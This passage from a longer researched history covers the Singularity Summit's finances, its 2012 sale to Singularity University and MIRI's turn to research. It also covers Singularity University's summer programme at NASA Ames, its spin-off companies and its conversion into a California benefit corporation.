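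Selling 800 tickets at the full price of $498 would have brought in $398,400 in 2009, about twice the reported income. Discounts probably explain much of the gap. Wood (2009), in *Registering for the Singularity*, mentioned 20 per cent off for early booking, and Aaronson (2009), in *The Singularity*, offered half price to readers of his computer science blog. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)*, listed further reductions for students, for people who mentioned the Summit on their blogs and for those who referred others. Speakers, journalists and volunteers presumably paid nothing. If 100 of the 800 came in free, the other 700 paid about $278 each on average, slightly more than half price. That is plausible but can't be confirmed, because the records don't show how many tickets were sold at each price and the reported income seems to include sponsorship.

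The Institute continued to discount tickets heavily. In 2010 a student who persuaded four others to pay full price before the end of June could attend free. Such discounts may help explain why the conference took in less money that year than in 2009, although a ticket at the door now cost $685.

Little of the income seems to have been profit. *SIAI* treats 2010 as the first year with a surplus, though its author had not yet seen that year's return. In February 2011 the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". The previous summer, McCabe had assured ticket buyers that almost all of their money would support research and academic work. The two statements can hardly both be true, and the staff's is more believable because they had no obvious reason to understate the surplus to a charity evaluator.

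Even a slight surplus may overstate what the Summit earned, because it is unclear whether the Institute counted Willey's salary among the conference's costs. She organised the Summit from 2010 to 2012, and in early 2011 she was one of the Institute's four full-time employees, paid about $50,000 a year. Large gifts mattered far more to the Institute's finances. Thiel alone gave $250,000 in the year before the interview, more than the 2010 Summit's entire income. The Institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, and a loss of that size could outweigh a small surplus.

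Ticket sales and donations also affected each other. Thiel and other donors promised to add two dollars to every dollar of ticket sales in 2008, so some gifts depended on the conference. But MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) noted that some supporters had donated less, or not at all, because they bought tickets.

### Where the large donors came from

In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it. About 35 people replied. Twenty-one had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his fan fiction about a Harry who applies scientific thinking to magic. MIRI did not break down the remaining answers, so at most about ten of these donors first found it through a Summit. The number is probably smaller, since some must have come through friends,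 news articles or other websites.

The survey could still miss much of the Summit's influence. It asked only about first contact, so a donor who read LessWrong, met the staff at the New York Summit and then began to give would count towards the blog. It covered only large donors, whereas a conference might do more to attract volunteers, researchers or people who give $50. It also took place more than a year after the sale, when MIRI had turned to technical research, which about half of the respondents mentioned as a reason for giving. Someone who had supported the Institute mainly for its public events would have had less reason to give in 2013, and so would have been less likely to be included in the survey.

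MIRI's other fundraising experience also suggests that a conference for the general public, such as the Summit, might interest many people in AI without turning them into donors. MIRI found it "very difficult" to win donors among people who had not already spent a long time with ideas about AI risk, rationality or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It therefore planned to send newcomers to those communities first and ask for money later.

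### The case for the Summit

*SIAI* argues that if a conference covers its costs, any recruits it brings the Institute are free. Its author had expected the Summit to lose money, and finished the study wanting to donate. The author pointed to coverage in *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *Time*, and hoped this would make experts less afraid of being ridiculed for working on AI risk.

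Myers's report in *Forbes* conveyed some of the Institute's message to the public. She quoted Michael Vassar's warning that people in a world after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are now. But she gave more space to Kurzweil, whom she called the singularity's "main man", and to driverless cars and medical implants. She also quoted a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, who had not attended the Summit and who said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. His remark suggests that four Summits had not yet made the subject familiar to the people most likely to build AI, though one student is weak evidence about a whole profession.

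MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) gives the Institute's own account of its gains in a tribute to Vassar, crediting him with building relationships with David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. All three spoke at Summits. Chalmers published two papers on the singularity, Marcus wrote about AI safety for general readers, and Tegmark was preparing a book with a section on the subject. The invitations to speak may have started these relationships, but the newsletter credits Vassar personally, and tributes tend to be generous.

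The newsletter also calls the sale of the Summit the nonprofit equivalent of a "successful exit", investors' term for selling a company at a profit. The sale is stronger evidence of value than praise, because a buyer had to pay. But it shows only what the event and its name were worth to Singularity University, which could be a great deal even if few visitors became interested in AI risk.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, took the risks of AI seriously but did not think the Institute a strong opportunity for donors, and the Summit's famous speakers did not persuade him otherwise. In June 2010 he announced on the GiveWell Blog that he would attend that year's Summit, and encouraged interested readers to do the same. He already knew the Institute from the blogs and from talking to Vassar. The organisers hoped to gain status from their guests, but in the interview six months after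 the event Karnofsky observed that many impressive people had loose connections with the Institute, for example as speakers, while few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

The staff replied by naming Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and found none. He was a donor by the time of that interview, eight months before he first spoke at a Summit.

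According to the newsletter, Vassar's most important contribution may have been turning internet discussions into local groups that met in person. He began building the New York group in 2006 and 2007, at least two years before the Summit came to the city. Early members such as Carl Shulman and Willey later joined the Institute's staff. The newsletter credits the Visiting Fellows programme, which brought people to work with the Institute for a few months, with building the Bay Area community. Staff told Karnofsky that this programme cost about $15,000 a month and almost paid for itself in donations. It was therefore a serious rival to the Summit as a way to recruit.

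The Summits did help these groups meet. Commenting on Yudkowsky's notice in 2009, Anna Salamon wrote that the Bay Area had frequent gatherings of LessWrong readers but none as large as the one at the 2008 Summit. She hoped New York would give East Coast readers the same chance, and suggested sharing hotel rooms and cars to save money. Other commenters disagreed about whom the event should serve. Aleksei Riikonen wanted it to impress outsiders such as the heads of large companies, and regarded a live webcast as a luxury for insiders. Kaj Sotala replied that people who watched together would form emotional bonds with the community.

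First-hand accounts from people who entered the field because of a Summit are hard to find. Razib Khan, who wrote about genetics for *Discover* magazine, attended in 2008 and 2010 and planned to return for the last one, in 2012. He wrote beforehand, in *Singularity Summit 2012* (Khan, 2012), that he looked forward to seeing friends from Berkeley's LessWrong community, whom he had not seen since he left the area. His report afterwards, also titled *Singularity Summit 2012* (Discover, 2012), described people who skipped every talk and spent the conference in the lobby.

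Khan also met a man attending his first Summit who kept talking about "Ray". Khan advised him to watch the exits when Kurzweil's turn came, and many of the volunteers and important guests did leave for the lobby. Khan thought people often discovered the singularity through Kurzweil's books and talks, and that those who then joined the community around the Institute learned that its members held many different opinions. This is only a regular visitor's impression, and it gives Kurzweil at least as much credit as the conference.

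## The 2012 sale of the Summit, from both parties' documents

The Singularity Institute was already negotiating to sell the Summit when Razib Khan attended the last one in October 2012. Singularity University had first approached the institute in late 2011, and they closed the deal in December 2012. Singularity University got the conference, a name and a web address in exchange for money for the institute's research. Neither side announced the amount. The institute also had to find a new name for itself.

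### From the first approach to the handover

The Institute's strategic plan of August 2011, written a few months before the approach, listed running the Summit every year among its four top priorities. In mid-2012 the Institute agreed to negotiate and provisionally decided to do less public outreach. MIRI later explained that the second decision depended on the first, and that the Institute would have kept running the Summit if the University had not bought it.

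The Institute carried on as usual during the talks. In late June 2012 it changed its main web address from singinst.org to singularity.org, according to Timelines. In its July newsletter, MIRI (2012) announced the new site and asked for donations for research and the coming Summit. According to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), donors gave the full $150,000 that the Institute's backers had promised to match, and two-day Summit tickets cost $635 until mid-August. The Institute sold singularity.org less than six months after moving to it.

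Singularity University also bought the news website Singularity Hub, which had warmly praised the 2009 Summit. The site announced the acquisition on 14 November 2012. The University wanted to use it to reach more readers with its own material.

Three weeks later, on 6 December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit and was also acquiring the Singularity Institute brand, including singularity.org. The Institute would continue under a name still to be chosen and help produce the Summit "in some succeeding years". In their announcements, neither side specified the number of years or promised a minimum number of conferences.

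The Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that changing its name was part of the deal. In the University's press release, however, Muehlhauser presented the change as something the Institute would do to prevent confusion. The Institute announced its new name on 30 January 2013 and opened a new website, intelligence.org, in February.

The old address took longer to transfer. It still forwarded visitors to intelligence.org in early July 2013, but the University was running it by 4 August. Losing the address does not seem to have hurt MIRI. Its new site averaged 28,613 visitors a month in 2013, about twice as many as the old one, although the forwarding must have helped for the first few months.

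MIRI also changed its name in older documents, so the copies on its website make the new name appear to have been in use earlier than it was. An appeal for donations from December 2012, for example, now uses "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", although a few mentions of "SI" remain.

### What each side said it wanted

Singularity University described the Summit as a leading conference "focused on Artificial Intelligence". That was generous, since only 44 of the 126 talks counted earlier were about AI risk or about building AI and robots. The University planned to make the conference broader still, with a programme based on the eight subjects it taught:

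- AI and robotics
- energy and environmental systems
- biotechnology and bioinformatics
- medicine and neuroscience
- networks and computing
- nanotechnology
- entrepreneurship
- design

Rob Nail, the University's chief executive, said the purchase would enrich its teaching and "innovation pipeline" and expand its global network. He praised the Institute's research on the implications of AI but did not say that the new Summit would include it.

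The University also had a commercial reason to connect the Summit with Kurzweil, its co-founder and by then its chancellor. Its press release begins by saying that the Institute founded the Summit in 2006, but ends by crediting Thiel and Kurzweil.

Muehlhauser gave the Institute's reasons in the same release. He said that the money would help it hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and that the new name would end the confusion between the two organizations. He also said the word "singularity" had taken on broader meanings since 2000.

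The Singularity Institute presented the sale to its supporters as the end of a phase. It had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. Muehlhauser now declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", meaning that the community had grown large enough to include researchers worth hiring, if the Institute could pay them.

This makes the change sound more planned than it was. The University's offer came first, and without it the Summit would have continued. But the August 2011 plan had already made research the first priority, so the offer probably hastened a change the Institute already wanted. Muehlhauser also understood the name's value to the buyer. In January 2013 he wrote that the deal gave the University "a key asset in the singularity brand space", as MIRI reported in its newsletter.

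### The price

Neither announcement gives a price. The figures ProPublica extracted from the Institute's tax returns do not either, though they contain a possible clue.

| Year | Asset sales | Total spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $0 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $332,324 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $365,806 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |
| 2014 | −$129,329 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |

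The Institute reported a gain of $332,324 from asset sales in 2012, after reporting no such sales in the previous two years. The column records gains and losses rather than sale prices, since the figure for 2014 is negative. If the 2012 gain came from selling the Summit, the price was probably close to it, because the Institute had built the conference itself. However, the extracts do not mention the Summit, and the Institute may have sold other things that year, or the University may have paid in instalments.

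The 2013 figure is even harder to interpret. During that fundraising year Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple currency exchange system, gave MIRI $525,000 worth of the cryptocurrency XRP. By late March 2014 MIRI had raised about $227,000 by selling roughly a quarter of its XRP. Even if all those sales took place in 2013 and the whole sum counted as a gain, about $139,000 of that year's figure must have come from something else. That remainder could equally have come from a further payment for the Summit or from other donated assets.

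MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the full tax return and an accountant's review for each of the two years. Any breakdown would be in those documents.

The use of the money is better documented than the amount. The Institute put most of it into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, so it could not spend that part on daily operations. It told supporters this while asking them for donations, in a drive that would match gifts up to $115,000. Supporters who had just heard about the sale might otherwise have concluded that the Institute no longer needed their money. The Institute extended the drive's deadline from 5 to 20 January 2013, and had raised $93,000 when it sent out that month's newsletter.

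The Institute ended 2012 with a surplus of $319,847. Without the asset gain, whatever its source, the Institute would have had a deficit of about $12,500.

### The reorganisation of 2012 and 2013

The Institute was giving up its rationality training as well as its conference. Since at least early 2012 it had been preparing to move the training to a separate body, with the working name "Rationality Group". In May it announced the name Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The new group ran five workshops that year, including one for entrepreneurs and one for mathematically gifted young people, and released an early version of a smartphone app called *The Credence Game*. By January 2013 it was a separate nonprofit with its own funding and Anna Salamon as director. Some donors who had supported the Institute's rationality work now gave to CFAR instead, as both organisations had intended.

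The Institute began trying out its new kind of work before the sale closed. In November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week in Berkeley working on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. The Institute mainly wanted to learn how large a research team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The participants themselves estimated that their result was worth one to three papers. The Institute was encouraged and held three more such workshops by September 2013.

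Several people who had done the Institute's public work left. Vassar had already resigned as president, though he stayed on the board. Amy Willey left at the end of 2012 because she had moved to Michigan and the Institute no longer had a Summit for her to organise. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January 2013. An executive assistant left in April, when MIRI said that a research organisation had different needs.

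MIRI's turn to research at first made the organisation smaller. Total spending fell by almost half in 2013, apparently mainly because MIRI no longer paid for the Summit or for CFAR. Spending on salaries, including execut​ives' salaries, fell from about $428,000 to about $301,000. Net assets more than doubled that year because MIRI raised much more than it spent. By spring 2014 it had three full-time Friendly AI researchers, was considering several more, and hoped to raise $1.7 million over the following year.

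MIRI did not replace the Summit with another large event. In 2013 its staff gave six talks for general audiences, at universities, technology companies and a meeting on effective altruism. Muehlhauser remembered audiences of between 15 and 50 people, for a total of about 195, roughly a quarter of the attendance at the 2009 Summit. About 65 people came to a party for MIRI's new name and about 75 to a book launch. Most of these guests were already close friends of MIRI. MIRI invited several well-known journalists to each event, but neither led to a major news story.

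Muehlhauser concluded that speaking directly to the public about AI risk did little good. He thought Yudkowsky's early appeals had attracted people with an "interest in future technology" when the Institute needed people who could reason well. In his view, writing about rationality drew a more useful audience, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had become the most common first contact among people who went on to help MIRI. In 2013 MIRI gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the story's opening chapters.

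This reasoning supports the sale, since a conference on future technology would tend to attract the first kind of audience. But Muehlhauser was assessing his own decision, and his 2013 talks were a poor guide to what the Summit might have achieved, because an hour at a technology company is very different from a weekend with hundreds of people and a famous programme.

### The Summit under its new owner

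Muehlhauser told supporters in January 2013 that the Summit was "in good hands". The University held no Summit that year. At the start of 2014 MIRI still expected to co-produce the conference for the next couple of years with "minimal effort", but the University controlled the schedule and had not set a date.

No jointly produced Summit appears to have followed. MIRI's list of talks ends with the meeting of October 2012. Its programme income, which had come almost entirely from the Summit, never exceeded about $30,500 a year from 2013 to 2024. The income is weaker evidence, because the University might have kept all the ticket money from a joint event.

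The absence of a conference suggests that the University may have wanted the name at least as much as the event. In little more than three weeks it had announced the purchase of a website, a conference and an institute's brand, all with "Singularity" in their names. The University was also converting from a nonprofit into a company in 2013, which may also explain the delay.

The company added franchises in Brazil and Australia in 2019 under what it called its Country Partner scheme. Singularity Summit Spain took place in Madrid in November 2024. In 2024 and 2025 the company also organised or took part in events in South Africa, Brazil and India. The audience in India included 120 students of engineering, business and computing, and the programme concentrated on AI, robotics and biotechnology. These events were close to the broad, educational conference that Nail had described in 2012, but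 they were held separately in several countries instead of as one large yearly meeting.

Timelines concludes that the University did not continue the Summit's original tradition, and finds some of its characteristics in EA Global, the conference of the effective altruism movement. Amy Willey, an organiser of the Summit, later organised EA Global in some years under her married name, Amy Willey Labenz.

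## Singularity University's summer programme at NASA Ames

Singularity University had run four summer courses in rented buildings at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley by the time it bought the Summit in 2012. It called the course the Graduate Studies Program and had every team of students design a project that could affect a billion people within ten years. The best-known companies to come out of the course have affected far fewer people, though they are a poor measure of what it did for its students.

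### From a book to a campus

Diamandis got the idea for the school while reading *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, published in the week of the launch. In 1987 he and two friends had started a similar school, the International Space University, which ran an intensive summer course on everything to do with space. According to Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009), he and one of those friends, Robert Richards, first discussed adding Kurzweil's ideas to that course, then decided there was enough material for a separate school.

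Unreasonable Group, which supports entrepreneurs, dates the first proposal to April 2007. Diamandis approached Kurzweil late that year, and the school's website, quoted in Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, mentioned an exploratory meeting in November. These dates are consistent if Diamandis and Richards worked on the plan for some months before taking it to Kurzweil. Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?* now gives a simpler account, in which Diamandis pitches the idea over dinner and he and Kurzweil are the founders.

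The founding meeting took place in a conference room at Ames on 20 September 2008. The technology writer Nicholas Carr described it on his blog, Rough Type. The speakers included Kurzweil, the Ames director Pete Worden, the Google co-founder Larry Page and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing. The organisers asked the few dozen people in the audience to keep the plan secret until the public launch. An IBM researcher who had blogged about the day soon removed his post.

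One guest was Salim Ismail, who had run Brickhouse, Yahoo's in-house workshop for new products. In Singularity University's *A most Singular project*, he explained that a partnership he had set up between Brickhouse and NASA led to his invitation. Ismail became the school's executive director. Kurzweil announced the school on 3 February 2009 at TED, a yearly conference of short talks in California.

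### What NASA did and did not provide

Many newspapers reported that NASA was backing the school. Cowing (2009) collected headlines from around the world in *Singularity University*, including "Google and Nasa back new school for futurists" from the *Financial Times*. Cowing, a former NASA employee who ran an independent website about the agency, was puzzled that NASA had published nothing. He first saw a press release from Ames at about one in the afternoon, some four hours after the school had issued its own.

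The school's release, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), began "With the support of NASA, Google" and named Worden as a founder. The release from Ames also called him a founder. Some reporters gave him the same prominence as Kurzweil and Diamandis, for example in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009).

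NASA (2009) later added a clarification to that release, stating that Worden had hosted the founding meeting and that he and other Ames staff had advised the founders. Otherwise, no NASA employee took part in running the school, and no Ames employee had a personal or financial interest in it. Staff could lecture there, as they could at other educational institutions, or attend as students. Stephanie Langhoff, the chief scientist at Ames, taught there in the first year.

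NASA rented the school its buildings under an "enhanced use lease". GAO's *Enhanced Use Leasing Program Needs Additional Controls* (2007), a review by the US government's audit office, explains that from 2003 NASA could rent out underused property at Ames and one other centre and keep the proceeds, or accept goods and services instead of cash. Neither NASA's release nor its clarification mentions a grant, a share in the school or any approval of the teaching.

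A lease can still include a hidden subsidy if the rent is too low. In 2022 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that Ames had not consistently charged its tenants fair market rent, and that NASA had lost millions of dollars as a result. The finding concerns Ames's leases in general and does not establish what Singularity University paid.

Despite the clarification, Wikipedia still listed NASA among the school's "corporate founding partners and sponsors" years later, citing the *Los Angeles Times* story. Because the school was new and unaccredited, it probably benefited more from having an address at a NASA centre than from the space itself.

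### Inside the course

The first course lasted nine weeks, from 29 June to 28 August 2009, and later ones lasted ten. About 1,200 people applied for 40 places. The fee was $25,000, but 25 of the students had full or partial scholarships, according to Singularity University's *SU names GSP-09 students* (2009). The founders hoped to take 120 people in the second year but took 80, from 1,600 applicants.

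Ismail told Terdiman, in *At Singularity U., Brains Meet the Future*, that the school looked for academic excellence, leadership or business experience, and an interest in global problems. The students were 31 on average and included doctors, company heads and an adviser to the president of Israel.

The organisers divided the summer into thirds. In the first part, students heard up to ten hours of lectures a day on the exponential technologies. In the second, they specialised in one or more of ten tracks:

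- future studies and forecasting
- policy, law and ethics
- finance and entrepreneurship
- networks and computing
- biotechnology
- nanotechnology
- medicine and neuroscience
- AI and robotics
- energy and ecological systems
- space and physical sciences

In the last part of the summer programme, participants worked in teams on the billion-person project, which the school called "Ten to the Ninth Power". There were no tests or papers.

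The Popular Science reporter sat in on a forecasting class in the fourth week. Its ten students had spent the morning in a zeppelin, looking at cloud formations and learning how a small aerospace business works. Their teacher, the hedge fund manager Melanie Swan, predicted a full simulation of a human brain by 2018 and thought people might be able to back up their minds even sooner. The students nodded and went on typing, but neither prediction came true. Much of the talk that summer was about business. When a class discussed cooling the planet by spraying seawater into the air to form clouds, one student suggested paying for it by shaping the clouds like company logos.

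Two of the students Terdiman interviewed, including Paul Lem, a doctor who already ran a bioscience company, compared the course to "drinking from a firehose". Sarah Sclarsic, who had been to medical school, said she had never before considered that quantum computing might be useful in health care. V. J. Anma, an entrepreneur, had come partly to meet investors and other ambitious people, and was satisfied. Nearly all the students told *Popular Science* that the course had exceeded their expectations. They spoke before or just after it ended, so they could judge the teaching and the people they had met, but not the results.

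The second year was just as intense, with days that began at nine in the morning and went on past ten at night, according to Wang (2010) in *On this Curriculum*. Each team chose one challenge from food production, water, space, home energy and making better use of waste. In one exercise, the students had eight minutes to write a business plan for using a terawatt of power. The farming team took about half a minute to decide to grow plants in both mist and nutrient solution.

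Critics told Wang that ten weeks was too short to create anything valuable in unfamiliar fields with immature technology. Diamandis replied that innovators should "fail early and fail often". That advice suits phone apps, which a team can rebuild in a weekend, better than houses or medical devices, where each attempt may take years and failures can hurt people.

Reports from the campus tended to be as optimistic as the programme itself. In a newspaper article about the 2014 course, Gretton (2014) introduced one of the lecturers, the brain researcher Ed Boyden, as the expected winner of a Nobel Prize that October, but the prize for medicine went to three other people.

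### What became of the companies

The four teams of 2009 presented their projects to an audience that included many investors. Gettaround wanted people to rent out their cars when not using them. Acasa planned to print houses from concrete, and Xidar planned to coordinate disaster relief through smartphones. One Global Voice planned to help people build applications for the slower phone networks common in poor countries. According to Wang, all four projects had become start-ups by September 2010.

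**Acasa** stalled early. Its team said it could build a prototype house and get regulatory approval in 16 months with $10 million, figures that an audience member called "optimistic". In late 2009 it was still looking for investors. A year later Devin Fidler, one of the 2009 students, was still raising money, apparently for the same venture.

Getaround, which dropped one "t" from its name, did much better for a time. In one weekend, the team built an iPhone app that could find, unlock and start a shared car. The app won a prize, and the team raised $250,000. Sclarsic, who worked on the project, said the team chose transport because the necessary technology already existed. The service launched in 2011 and eventually covered more than 1,000 cities in eight countries, according to PYMNTS's *Carsharing Marketplaces Getaround and HyreCar Wind Down US Operations*. But the company ran short of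 cash and announced in February 2025 that it was closing its American business.

Getaround then sold its European business, which merged with a Danish competitor, GoMore. Tech.eu's *Getaround Europe and GoMore merge to create Europe’s largest peer-to-peer carsharing network* (2026) gives the merged group more than five million users in 11 countries. That is about half of one per cent of the school's target of a billion people, and it overstates the school's reach because it includes GoMore's customers. Getaround had also built much of its European business by buying two existing companies, Drivy and Nabobil, in 2019.

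The American parent company had little left to run. On 26 August 2026 all five of its directors resigned, including co-founder Sam Zaid. The sole new director, Craig Jalbert, specialises in winding companies down, according to secwatch.observer's *Getaround board and CRO resign; Jalbert named sole director, President, CFO* (2026). The original company behind the first summer's most prominent project had thus failed after about 17 years, although the car-sharing service survives in Europe under other owners.

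**Matternet**, which a group from the school launched in 2011, is still growing. Its founders wanted to use drones to carry goods in developing countries with poor roads. By 2015 it had shown that it could deliver medicine to such places, but it was turning to business customers and planned to sell them drones for $5,000 each or lease them for about $1,000 a month (Fortune, 2015). Since then it has worked mainly for hospitals in rich cities. *Europe as Matternet's untapped market*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports more than 50,000 commercial deliveries in European cities.

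In April 2026 Matternet announced flights between two hospital sites in central London for Britain's National Health Service (Matternet, 2026). It has since raised $33 million and become the first publicly reporting company devoted entirely to drone delivery, according to DroneDJ's *Matternet goes public as drone delivery momentum builds* (2026). Even if each of the 50,000 European deliveries had helped a different person, Matternet would have needed 20,000 times as many to reach a billion people. But a head count treats the quick delivery of a blood sample as equal to an hour's car hire, though the delivery may matter much more to the patient than the hire does to the driver.

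Made In Space came out of the 2010 course. It built the first 3D printer to work in orbit, which made its first part aboard the International Space Station in November 2014. Redwire, a larger space company, bought it in 2020. The printer was a technical achievement, but only a handful of astronauts and engineers used it directly.

In 2018 the chief executive, Rob Nail, admitted that the school was nowhere near its billion-person aim. The first class's ten-year deadline passed in 2019. A project that started with 1,000 users would have had to quadruple them every year for ten years to reach a billion. Students put an exponential curve in every presentation in 2009, but steady improvement in computer chips does not make a company's customers multiply nearly that fast. Growth also depends on car owners trusting strangers and on aviation regulators approving each drone route.

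### Why famous companies cannot measure a course

A list of the school's best-known companies would look impressive even if the course had done nothing for the average student, because successful companies attract investors and reporters while failed ones close their websites. Nail told Wang that the first class had produced about 3,000 ideas, or 75 per student, so it is not surprising that a few were good.

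The school accepted one applicant in thirty, partly because they had already started or led something, and some of them would have founded companies anyway. The ideas didn't always depend on the school either, since Drivy, Nabobil and GoMore offered services much like Getaround's without having come out of the course.

A fair comparison would include every student and every project, even the projects that failed, and would also follow a similar group of people who did not attend. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a natural choice, and there should have been plenty of them among the 1,200 who applied in the first year. The school could have made the comparison fairer by choosing at random among equally good finalists. Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as affecting someone, and check both groups after the same number of years.

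They would also need several years of students, because a handful of start-ups usually account for most of the total success, and one lucky company could decide the result for a class of 40. Even if the students did come out ahead, the reason might be the investors they met rather than the lectures. That difference would hardly matter to someone like Anma, who came largely for the introductions, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to know whether teaching people about exponential technologies helps them solve large problems.

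Counting only start-ups can also understate the programme's effects, because it misses students who advised governments or went back to research. Popular Science suggested that the school's most lasting influence might be its network of former students.

### How much of the course was about the singularity

Judging by the timetable and the projects, little of the summer programme dealt with the singularity. Of the ten tracks, future studies, which Kurzweil chaired with the forecaster Paul Saffo, came closest to the subject. The AI and nanotechnology tracks were also relevant, and the track on policy, law and ethics could cover the dangers. But by December 2012, when the University listed eight teaching subjects, it had dropped future studies and policy and added design.

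Kurzweil seems to have had little to do with the daily teaching in 2009, and Ismail had not read any of his books when he took the job. Richards admitted that the founders had weighed the risk of being seen as the "Church of Ray". *Popular Science* concluded that the link with Kurzweil was mainly a marketing tool for attracting attention and good teachers.

The assignment also gave students no reason to plan for the singularity, or for machines matching human intelligence, even if they accepted Kurzweil's forecast. They had to start with existing technology and reach a billion people by 2019, which was 26 years before his date for the singularity and ten years before his date for human-level machines.

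The school would probably answer that it was teaching the early stages of the same trend. In 2009, Kurzweil called the singularity "an outcome of the exponential growth of information technology" and said this growth was already happening. He told Wang in 2010 that the school did not just discuss life extension or how to copy the brain. "The focus is on the here and now," he said. He wanted students to apply fast-improving technology to existing problems and to think about the legal and social problems it would bring.

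That answer works for accelerating change but not for an intelligence explosion. Knowing that computing gets cheaper every year barely helps a student work out how to give a self-improving machine good goals.

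## Singularity University as a company

Students on the summer programme at Ames looked for ways to help a billion people, but the school also needed paying customers. It found them among executives, who came for a week or less to hear about the same technologies. In 2013 the school changed from a nonprofit to a company.

### The conversion

The school's original purpose was to "prepare humanity for accelerating technological change". In July 2012 Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site, reported that the school might become a for-profit business by the end of the year. A spokesman said it had not made a final decision, but state records already listed a corporation called Singularity Education Group. In 2013 this company took over "Singularity University" as its trading name.

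While it planned its conversion to a company, the school also took more control of its students' work. It could now demand part-ownership of software students developed, Higher Ed Dive reported. It could also stop former students from turning a project into a start-up if they were not "in good standing" or if the business conflicted with the school's mission. Some faculty thought this would help the school keep up with technology, while others thought it would stop people sharing what they knew. The conversion made these powers more significant, because a nonprofit has to keep any gains from such holdings for its mission, whereas a company can pass them on to its shareholders.

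### What a benefit corporation has to do

Singularity Education Group is a benefit corporation. The California Legislature's *Benefit corporations* (2011), which created this kind of company in the state, requires it to pursue a "material positive impact on society and the environment" as well as profit. Its directors must consider how a decision would affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment. They don't have to put any of these first unless the company has declared a particular public benefit to be its priority.

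The company must measure its impact against a standard written by an independent body, but it chooses the standard and writes the yearly report itself. Section 14630 of the California Corporations Code requires the report to explain that choice, describe how much public benefit the company created, and mention anything that hindered it. The board must also state whether, in its opinion, the company failed to pursue its purpose.

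The act does little to make a benefit corporation carry out its mission. Directors owe no legal duty to the people the company is supposed to help, and nobody can claim damages from them for the company's failure to produce a public benefit. The act does, however, protect the mission fairly well from sudden change. A company needs two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares to become a benefit corporation or to stop being one, and shareholders who object can make it buy them out at a fair price.

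People often confuse a benefit corporation with a "B Corp". *I Want to Be a B Corp* (2020), a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a B Corp holds a private certificate, like an organic food label, from a nonprofit called B Lab. A benefit corporation doesn't need the certificate, but B Lab expects corporations that want one to become benefit corporations where state law allows it. A business that isn't a corporation, such as a partnership, can also get the certificate, according to Wolters Kluwer, which publishes legal and compliance information.

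On its help pages, Singularity University calls itself a "for-profit certified California Benefit Corporation". The word "certified" is confusing because a California company takes on this status by changing its articles, not by passing an assessment. It is unclear whether the company ever held B Lab's certificate. Sustainability Tracker's profile *Singularity Education Group* displays the B Corp logo, but the profile is unverified and misspells the company's name.

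### The free course and the paid week

Singularity University charged for its summer course from the start and made it free only in 2015, two years after the school became a business. That January, the school announced that Google would give $1.5 million a year for two years to the course, by then renamed the Global Solutions Program (Singularity University, 2015). Winners of sponsored contests around the world already filled many of the places, and Google's money would make the rest free.

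The previous summer's fee had been almost $30,000, including room and board, according to *Singularity University summer GSP now free (for those who get in.)*, a post on the blog Brad Ideas by Brad Templeton, the school's head of computing and networking. At that price the 80 places were worth about $2.4 million, so Google's gift would have covered about 50 of them. If the course cost more than that total to run, Google's share was smaller.

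Singularity University earned money from programs for executives. In December 2012 about 80 people paid up to $12,000 each, or as much as $960,000 in total, for seven days at Ames, according to *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013), a magazine report. Bloomberg reported that the price was $14,500 by 2019. 104 executives paying that price in full would have matched a year of Google's support. These figures are revenue before the cost of speakers, rooms and food.

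| Year | Course | Length | Fee | Fee per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Summer course | 9 weeks | $25,000 | About $2,800 |
| 2012 | Executive course | 7 days | Up to $12,000 | Up to $12,000 |
| 2014 | Summer course | 10 weeks | Almost $30,000 | Almost $3,000 |
| 2015 | Summer course | 10 weeks | Free | Free |
| 2019 | Successor to the summer course | 6 weeks, plus a year online | $30,000 | About $5,000 |
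| 2019 | Executive course | 1 week | $14,500 | $14,500 |
| 2026 | Executive course | 5 days | $15,900 | $15,900 |

An executive paid roughly five times as much per week as a summer student had in 2014. Templeton called the summer course the most rewarding part of his job, but he was also looking for more speakers for the short corporate programmes, which were growing and were held worldwide. The company also added conferences, including ones in Sydney in 2018 and Athens in 2019.

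Large firms also supported the school in other ways. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in May 2014 that the school's "corporate founders" included Google, Cisco, Genentech, Nokia and Autodesk. The report concerned an official of the school who had registered four super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The official explained that "a number of millionaires and billionaires" came through the school and might contribute. The school said it had not authorised the committees, and the official moved to close all four.

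### "Create scarcity to sell abundance"

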